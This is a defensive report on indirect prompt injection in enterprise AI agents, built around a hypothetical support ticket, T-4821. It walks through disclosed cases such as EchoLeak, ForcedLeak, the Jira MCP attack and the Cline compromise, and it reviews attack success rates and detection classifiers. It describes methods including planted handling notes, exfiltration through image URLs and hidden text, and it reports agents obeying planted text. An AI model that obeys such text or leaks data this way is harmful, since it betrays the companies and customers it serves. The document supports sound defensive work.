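# Responding to Prompt Injection from Tickets, Documents and Web Pages in Enterprise AI Workflows

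## How a ticket, document or web page can redirect an AI workflow

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An attacker gets instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them as though they came from someone authorized to give them. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the simplest form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the attacker has no access to the system and instead leaves instructions in a web page, email or file that the model later retrieves for someone else. The paper called this indirect prompt injection, a term still in use.

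The question was partly hypothetical in 2023, but it is much less so now that companies let models work through support queues, inboxes and shared folders. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft described indirect injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications.

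According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP also conceded that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard against it, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers mostly still had easier ways in. Researchers have shown that the technique works on commercial products (the best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025), but nobody has a good figure for how often criminals use it.

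### Ticket T-4821

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a support agent that can read tickets, search internal documents, update customer records, send email, change mail settings and issue refunds. At 09:02 it reads ticket T-4821. Most of the ticket is an ordinary complaint, but a passage further down is written like an internal handling note. It contains an instruction for whoever processes the ticket to send customer data to an address outside the company.

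A human support worker would probably find the passage odd and flag it. The agent may also ignore it, but if it complies, the attacker has needed only a contact form, without a password, malware or contact with any employee. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it directly to the victim's system. A support queue is especially exposed to active delivery because its purpose is to accept text from strangers.

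Attackers can plant instructions in a ticket, a shared document, a web page or the data that another program returns. Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection, and that attackers can hide the text from human readers by making it white on a white background or using non-printing characters.

### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a support agent goes through much the same steps:

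1. A person or an automatic trigger asks the agent to deal with T-4821. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces one of two things: a final message, or a tool call, which is a request to another system. Here it asks for the text of T-4821.
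3. The surrounding software retrieves the ticket.
4. The software appends the ticket's text to the existing prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model. This is ingestion, the moment at which outside material enters the model's context.
5. The model chooses again, now with the ticket's contents in front of it. The loop continues until the model produces a message in place of a tool call.

The division of labour between steps 2 and 3 is important but easy to miss. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments, and other code carries the request out. A model that has been deceived by T-4821 has therefore only asked for an email to be sent. Conventional software, which a ticket cannot persuade, could still refuse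 that request.

In step 4, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so the planted passage stays in the context for every later choice in that session. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. He also describes a housekeeping process in which Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter version that preserves the gist. That summary could keep the gist of a planted instruction even after the ticket's wording and any mention of T-4821 are gone.

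### Why labels do not make a boundary

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. The well-understood fix is to send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is misleading because web developers may expect a similar fix. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in a sequence. It therefore processes the company's instructions and the complaint in T-4821 in the same way.

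Developers label the parts of a prompt. OpenAI's interface, for instance, gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). Anthropic's returns a tool's output in a marked block, but that block is part of a message with the user role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. The model has learned to give weight to labels, but other influences can outweigh that training.

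Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally represent the role of a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels varied, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of a model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The result depended almost entirely on the passages' style rather than their labels.

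That conversation is a single case on one fairly small open model, but the paper reports the same pattern in others. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most. This correlation could have another cause, but in a further experiment, rewording planted text to keep its argument and remove its characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. That drop would be hard to explain if models relied on the label. A handling note that sounds like the company's own procedures is therefore more serious than its position at the bottom of a customer's complaint suggests.

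One problem with training a model never to obey anything it retrieves is that agents often have to. A support agent that looks up the refund procedure, for example, is supposed to follow it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this with a web browser, which also loads new code while it runs. A browser can generally identify which address a script came from and confine the script accordingly, but an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no equivalent way to confine it. The researchers conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it.

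They also conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself. David C is a little more cautious and thinks it "very possible" that no complete fix will ever arrive. Neither offers a proof, and measured attack success rates vary a great deal with the model and the attacker's persistence. Whether or not these views are right, an agent in a company's support queue will probably ignore most planted text, but the company cannot count on it to ignore all of it.

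### Writing and acting

The damage from a prompt injection depends on who or what uses the model's output. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, distinguishes generative AI, whose output is meant for people to use, from agentic AI, which acts through other software. David C's example of an indirect injection involves generative AI. A recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the system to approve it. The system then gives the CV a bad score, which the recruiter may or may not catch.

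If the company in the T-4821 case had only a summarising tool, the planted passage might produce a misleading summary or a recommendation to forward some files, but a person would still have to act on it. The support agent can send the email without anyone's involvement.

Microsoft describes how a tool that can't send anything can still leak data. The planted text gets the model to include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to display the image, it contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data, without the user clicking anything. So a company that wants to class a system as "text only" also has to check whatever displays the text.

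Microsoft sorts the harms into data exfiltration, which means sending information to the attacker, and unintended actions, which depend on the agent's tools. T-4821 is an attempt at exfiltration through an ordinary email. The same agent could also change mail settings and issue refunds, and a differently worded ticket could have been used to trigger either action. Microsoft also notes that many injections do no harm, because any text in a prompt influences the output somewhat and only some of that influence affects security.

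### Whose permissions the agent uses

The agent has permission to see other customers' records, but the person who wrote T-4821 does not. The agent got this permission in one of two ways.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, part of the documentation for a widely used ticketing platform, describes two ways to set an agent's permissions. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user" with the identity and roles of whoever invoked it, though administrators can narrow those roles. Alternatively, the company can create a dedicated "AI user" with fixed roles, which may exceed those of the employee who starts the agent. The documentation also warns that the access lists in the agent-building tool control who may start an agent but do not limit what it can reach once it is running.

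Microsoft's *What are agent identities* similarly distinguishes delegated access, where the agent uses a person's rights, from autonomous access, where it uses its own. Microsoft lists customer support assistants among the typical users of delegated permissions. However, if a new ticket starts a support agent automatically, ServiceNow runs the agent in a system session, and there may be no person who asked it to act.

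Either arrangement gives the attacker a confused deputy, the security term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without authority can steer. Older confused deputies were bugs that programmers could fix. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the confusion comes from how the model works.

Actions caused by planted text can be hard for investigators to recognise afterwards. Suppose the agent follows the planted text, searches for customer data and then sends an email. Both actions come from a valid account with the necessary permissions, and support agents routinely do both. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar problem, in which an attacker steers a procurement agent into changing contracts and approving payments. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes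 late. The scenario is hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound, because an access log records which account took an action and not whose text prompted it.

Separate identities for agents help a little. Microsoft's identity service marks an agent's sign-ins as those of an AI agent, so investigators can tell them from an employee's. When an agent uses access delegated by an employee, a log that records only the acting account could lead investigators to blame an employee who did nothing wrong.

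### Quarantine, trace, restrict

When somebody at the company finally notices the odd passage in T-4821, the response has three tasks.

To quarantine the injected text, the company needs to keep it but prevent every agent from reading it or its derived copies, such as search index entries, summaries and notes in an agent's long-term memory. Deleting the ticket would destroy evidence and might not remove the danger. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection could persist across sessions by causing an agent to copy it into memory.

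The purpose of tracing is to find out which actions, if any, the text caused. Any session in which T-4821 or a copy of it entered the context is an exposed session, but not necessarily a compromised one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, and a detector's alert may establish only that an injection was present. The order of events doesn't prove causation either. If the agent read the ticket at 09:02 and sent an email soon afterwards, the email might have been a normal reply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. An investigator needs to make the same distinctions. The agent trace, which is the agent platform's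 own record, may show what was in the context when the model initiated the email. The logs of the mail system and customer database show whether anything left.

Restricting means deciding what agents may still do on their own while those answers are missing. This decision cannot wait for the tracing to finish, which may take days. But if a company switches off every agent at the first suspicious ticket, its staff will soon stop reporting them. The usual compromise is to require an authorised person's approval for high-impact actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse, reach outside the company, move money or change access. For the support agent, these are emails to outside addresses, changes to mail settings, and refunds.

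## Disclosed attacks and what they show about response

Most public knowledge of prompt injection in business software comes from security researchers who attacked a product, told its vendor and later published their findings. Their demonstrations prove that an attack was possible, and planted text on a live website shows that someone attempted one, but very few published cases document damage to a real organisation. Headlines often don't distinguish between demonstrations, attempts and damage, so a response team has to do so itself.

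### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), they withheld the details until June, by which time Microsoft had dealt with it.

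*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's first-hand account of the attack, which started with an email from outside the company that nobody had to open. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search brought up the email along with genuine material. The text planted in the email then got Copilot to pick out sensitive data and leak it through an image's web address, the method Microsoft describes for tools that can't send anything. Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including earlier chat messages and files it had fetched.

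Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, but Ravia found that the planted text could also stop it from citing the email. An investigator would therefore need a record of everything Copilot had retrieved, because the citations could omit the injected source. The data left through one of Microsoft's own web services, so the targeted company's network logs might have shown only traffic to Microsoft. The email would still have been in the mailbox unless somebody had deleted it.

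Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so only Microsoft could repair the flaw. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves in the meantime. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. However, Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting works as described, it would have kept the attacker's email from reaching Copilot, but employees could no longer have asked Copilot about messages from customers. A company that uses Copilot should find out before an incident whether its employees can work without that ability.

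Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers needed to do nothing, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed no exploitation in its assessment, which appears in the flaw's database entry, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The agency recorded that assessment three days after the disclosure, which left little time for an independent investigation. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

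The same entry carries two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both are based on what an attacker could do, not on a count of victims. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use.

In a commentary on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the software developer Simon Willison described the attack as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out. This helps a response team because removing any one of the three stops the leak. A team that knows how data gets out may be able to block that route in minutes, while finding every copy of a planted instruction may take days.

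### Planted text in forms and tickets

The security company Noma found a similar attack path, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a public web form into sales records. Noma's disclosure, which a forum user reposted as *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), describes a test in which the researchers typed instructions into the form's description field. Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to deal with that lead. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions, which made it look up other leads' email addresses and send them out in an image URL.

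The image address used a domain that Salesforce still listed as trusted, even though its registration had lapsed and Noma had bought it for $5. A company that checked outgoing traffic against Salesforce's list of trusted domains would have found nothing wrong.

The text could sit in the database until somebody asked about it, so an investigator would need to find out both when the form arrived and when an agent first read it, which might be weeks later. The evidence also stays in the customer database, where staff can search for it. Noma advised companies to audit all their existing leads for odd instructions or formatting. If a company found planted text, it would have to check whether an agent had acted on it by looking for a query that reached other customers' records soon after an agent opened the suspicious lead.

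Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates Salesforce's fixes to 8 September, and the public disclosure came on 25 September. Salesforce recovered the lapsed domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These measures keep data from leaving by that route, but planted text can still reach an agent, and an agent with permission to send email or edit records might still misuse it. Customers also needed to check old leads and enforce the list of trusted addresses. Noma presents ForcedLeak as a researcher's demonstration and reports no victims.

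The closest published match to the T-4821 example is an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger demonstrated it for the network security company Cato Networks in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer processed it with an AI tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The tool followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collecting internal data that the outsider had no right to see and writing it back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

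The attack needed no email or outside web address. The software would have handled the leak as an ordinary ticket edit, and the log would probably have shown the engineer's account making it. A company that requires approval only for emails and payments would have let it through. Customers can read the replies on a ticket, so posting one can send data outside the company. It should count as a high-impact action whenever the agent has just read internal records. An investigator could search the ticketing log for an account that reads several unrelated records and then immediately writes to a ticket that an outsider opened.

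No single patch would remove this risk. In a note to customers, Atlassian calls using such AI connections a "customer-elected action" and advises companies to give the AI as little access as possible, log everything it does and require human approval before it changes data. Cato recommends blocking tool calls that create, add or edit, or raising an alert on them. Cato sells a product that does this, but the advice is still reasonable. These controls would be tiresome for a help desk whose agent writes replies all day, so such a help desk might apply them only to tickets from outside the company.

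Cato's researchers also searched the web and found many public Atlassian service portals, whose owners might be exposed, but Cato doesn't say that anyone had attacked them. Other tools that read tickets are also at risk. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrated a Jira ticket that made Cursor, an AI code editor, leak secrets from a code repository or a developer's computer. In that case, the help desk's logs would show where the text came from, but most of the evidence of its effects would be on the developer's machine.

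### The Cline compromise

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, was more than a demonstration. In December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI bot to sort the issues users file on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. These issues are in effect public tickets, so anyone with a GitHub account could write text that the bot would read. The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude and could execute commands on its host machine.

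Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains why this was worse than it looked. The bot only had permission to read the code and write to issues, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. An attacker who took control of the bot could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal the credentials used for publishing. A list of the bot's permissions would not have revealed this route, so working out how far an exposed session could reach means checking both its permissions and what it shared with other systems.

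The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. His account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), lists three more attempts to reach Cline over the next five weeks, none of which got a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within half an hour.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had already opened the issue on 28 January with instructions for the bot in the title, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and says in a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he never conducted overt tests on the real one. But the copy was public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the technique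 there.

On 17 February somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

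Cline calls the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker took no user data. Bargury disagrees, calling the severity "as high as it gets". Cline's assessment covers only the actual outcome, and Bargury is right about the potential harm because the same credential could have published real malware.

The link between the planted issue and the stolen credential is strong but partly circumstantial. Khan noticed unusual failures in the nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February that matched the traces of a known cache-poisoning tool he had written. When he first published, he thought the bot was the most obvious way in but was not certain. The issue Bargury recovered fits the timing. None of the three accounts includes a record of the bot's session on 28 January, which could have shown directly whether it obeyed. Claude complied every time in Khan's tests on the copy,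 so it very probably did so here. A company that keeps full agent traces can check this directly instead of inferring it from build failures and a deleted title.

Cline made its most damaging mistake during the response. On 9 February its staff tried to replace all the publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed one. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked. Cline replied that it had revoked all of them and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was accurate, but it could show only that nobody had used the credentials yet, and someone used them six days later.

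Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a dashboard. It has also removed the AI bot, stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. After the unauthorised release, it widened its audit to every version published since 21 December, the day the bot went live, and compared each one with the source code. That was the right period to check, because an audit starting from Khan's publication, or even from the unauthorised release, would have left out the weeks when the attacker was most likely to be active.

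Cline was responsible for all of the repairs because it had chosen the bot's tools, let strangers trigger it and placed it next to the release process. A more resistant model might have ignored the planted title, but this setup allowed the attack to succeed if the model failed once.

### Web pages written for agents

Attackers who set up malicious web pages usually have no particular company in mind, and wait for an agent to find the page in a search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, described two such campaigns in mid-2026. In one, a site posing as the documentation for a programming library used text hidden from human visitors to tell agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. Zscaler found ten code repositories that the same person had set up to lead to similar sites.

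To see whether the trick worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler describes this as "measurable real-world impact", but the test involved no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

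The small price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, says it could keep a payment below the thresholds for fraud alerts and the spending limits that companies set for agents. A rule requiring approval only above $50, for example, would let all of these payments through. Banker recommends human approval for every payment. The company that runs the agent can impose that rule itself, although it has no control over the website.

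The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. An agent fooled this way may only pass a bad address to an employee or store it for later. The company's business systems might show no action, so the agent trace would have to record which pages the agent had read.

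Wider surveys suggest that planted instructions are common online but serious attacks are rare. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for typical injection phrases, had a model judge the intent behind them and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers and requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, mostly using crude methods. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but remained small. Google does not give the underlying count.

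*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports injections on thousands of pages. Most of the injections reused a few templates, so a count of pages will overstate the number of people behind them.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sounds more alarming because it states that attackers are actively using the technique. Its main example is a scam advertisement, reported in December 2025, with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a reviewing system in use. Both surveys found real attempts, but neither documented a victim.

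Criminal interest has probably grown since then. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. But the clearest confirmed use in late 2026 came from a large technology company, Alibaba Cloud. In December, it said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba described the prompts as part of its measures against abuse. The admission establishes who sent them, which investigators can rarely do, but not how much data the agents handed over. It also means that a company can't treat text as safe merely because it comes from an established supplier.

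### What case reports leave out

Companies cannot use these reports to estimate how likely they are to be attacked, because researchers choose products that are popular or interesting to break and publish when they succeed. Many also work for companies that sell defences. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. Such a cluster reflects what researchers were working on and provides little evidence about criminal activity.

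The July reports also show how loosely people use the term "prompt injection". In one, the security company Manifold found that a malicious browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email and calendar. The assistant was responding to a forged click on one of its built-in tasks, not to instructions in something it had read, so quarantining documents wouldn't have helped. In September, Townsend (2026) described a breach in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. This wasn't prompt injection either, because the agent was the attacker's own tool, not a company's agent redirected by planted text.

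Incident databases can overstate the evidence of harm. An entry in the OECD's public monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns that Zscaler found, but Zscaler's report documents no such losses. The OECD discloses that an AI system wrote the entry's summary, but anyone counting incidents from the database could easily include an undocumented loss.

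The opposite error, missing attacks that did happen, is harder to measure. Web surveys like Google's cover only public pages, not a company's tickets, mailboxes or shared documents. An employee targeted through EchoLeak might have seen only a normal answer from Copilot. If a company doesn't record what its agents read, it can't link stolen data it later discovers to an injection, so it can't report the injection.

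Cline's case came to light under unusually good conditions. Khan was already watching the build logs, the attacker published the altered package where anyone could inspect it, and an independent archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue. A private support queue has no outside archive, so if the author of T-4821 could withdraw the ticket after the agent had read it, the company would have only its own records to show that the ticket had existed.

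## How often models obey planted text and how often filters catch it

When Adnan Khan tested planted text on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude obeyed it every time. The newest models obey much less often, but the published figures vary. Most are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model followed the planted instructions. For leading models in late 2026, these rates range from zero to more than half, and the same model can score at either end depending on the test.

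### Current attack success rates

The most detailed figures come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 report on its tests of the model. The security company Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the first three tests below, and Anthropic built the browsing test.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Tries | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
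|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Reused from public contests | Up to 15 | 0.1% after one try, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
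| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Written by professionals against an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The contest attacks almost never worked. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble a support agent's job, the success rate was 0.0% even after 15 tries. However, people had written those attacks for other models, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The coding attacker, by contrast, had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Nobody attacking a company's support queue can do that, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test rather than a forecast. The risk to a real company probably lies somewhere in the wide range between these results.

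When Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity content triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but those attacks may have been easier to resist, since the filter didn't divert requests at random. Anyone investigating an exposed session needs to know which model was running, and they may not be able to tell from the product name.

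*FrontierBreach*, a ranking by the security company PromptArmor, covers newer models from more developers. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers had found in the real world. Attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.4%, and most often against xAI's Grok 4.5, at 91.4%. The rates were 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, with margins of error of about four percentage points each, so their order could be chance. The leaderboard is marked "k=5", which probably means five runs of each case. It doesn't list which safeguards were on.

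Anthropic describes its models as substantially more robust than competitors' against the contest attacks. After 15 tries, the attack success rate was 9.2% for the best rival and between 24% and 53% for most. PromptArmor ranks two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude. The two rankings cover different models and attacks, so both could be right, and neither is a good reason to choose one leading model over another.

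Other developers have published less. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks, while Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, with Sol at 33.3%. A buyer also needs to know what kind of injection a score covers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection well, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

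Two other tests in 2026 found much higher rates. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without a filter, attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. A language model generated the attacks during the test, whereas many older tests repeat one fixed text. The scenarios also left it unclear what the user had authorised, which is common at work. For example, an employee who asks an agent to "sort out" a ticket hasn't said whether it may email anybody. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), of the security company Alice, tested eight models in 147 workplace scenarios, and every model failed in most of them.

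Both tests came out before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which may explain part of the gap, but the choice of attacks probably explains more. A test can't rank models if every attack fails, so its designers look for attacks that work, and PromptArmor advertises its high success rates as a strength. Security companies also benefit from alarming results, as developers do from reassuring ones. These rates are useful for comparing models within a test, but a company can't use them to predict what share of planted tickets its own agent will obey.

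### One try and many tries

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Participants could see the conversation before writing their text, watch how the model responded and try again. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

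Those percentages are out of all attempts, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Overall, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted.

A low rate per attempt also gives little protection against somebody who keeps trying. Suppose that each planted ticket has a 1% chance of working and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of *n* tickets fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one works is:

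1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 10% after ten tickets, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200.

Real attempts aren't independent, and assuming they are can greatly overstate how quickly repeated attempts succeed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, controlled a computer screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight tries would give a 79% chance of at least one success. In the test, it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. Attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed many times in others.

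Anthropic's coding tests show the same unevenness. An earlier version of the automated attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its tries against Fable 5.1 with safeguards on. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about 39 of them within 200 tries each, but it broke 18. A company therefore can't estimate its own risk from an average, because its workflow may be one of the weak ones. It has to test that workflow with its own tools and instructions and repeat each attack many times.

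Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an agent that ignores a planted passage may answer the rest of the ticket without anyone learning of the attempt. Repetition exposes an attacker only if the company records failed attempts and notices that many came from one sender or used similar wording. An attacker can also send the same text to a thousand companies, each of which will see only one attempt.

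### What a detection classifier inspects

Many companies add a detection classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to tell injected text from harmless text. The classifier scores each new item for signs of an injection, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which it blocks the item or raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text.

Anthropic uses two kinds of classifier in its products. The first kind, which it calls probes, inspects the result of a tool call before the model acts on it and flags content that looks like a planted instruction. In the T-4821 case, a probe would examine the ticket after the software retrieved it. The second kind inspects the tool calls that the model requests and blocks those that look dangerous, so it would examine the email to the outside address. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode", and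 it stopped every attack in the browsing test.

An attacker has to get past both classifiers, which Anthropic presents as independent obstacles. If each classifier missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But the errors may well be related. A ticket that asks the agent to send a customer's file to "their new address" reads like an ordinary request, and the resulting email looks like an ordinary email. If every attack that fooled one classifier also fooled the other, the combined miss rate would still be 10%. The true figure will usually lie between the two.

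Incoming business text is especially hard to classify because it is full of legitimate instructions. A customer writes "please forward this to your billing team", and a refund procedure lists steps to follow. T-4821 imitates an internal handling note, so a classifier has to determine whether the command belongs in that document, not just whether the text contains one. That may depend on facts outside the text, such as who wrote it.

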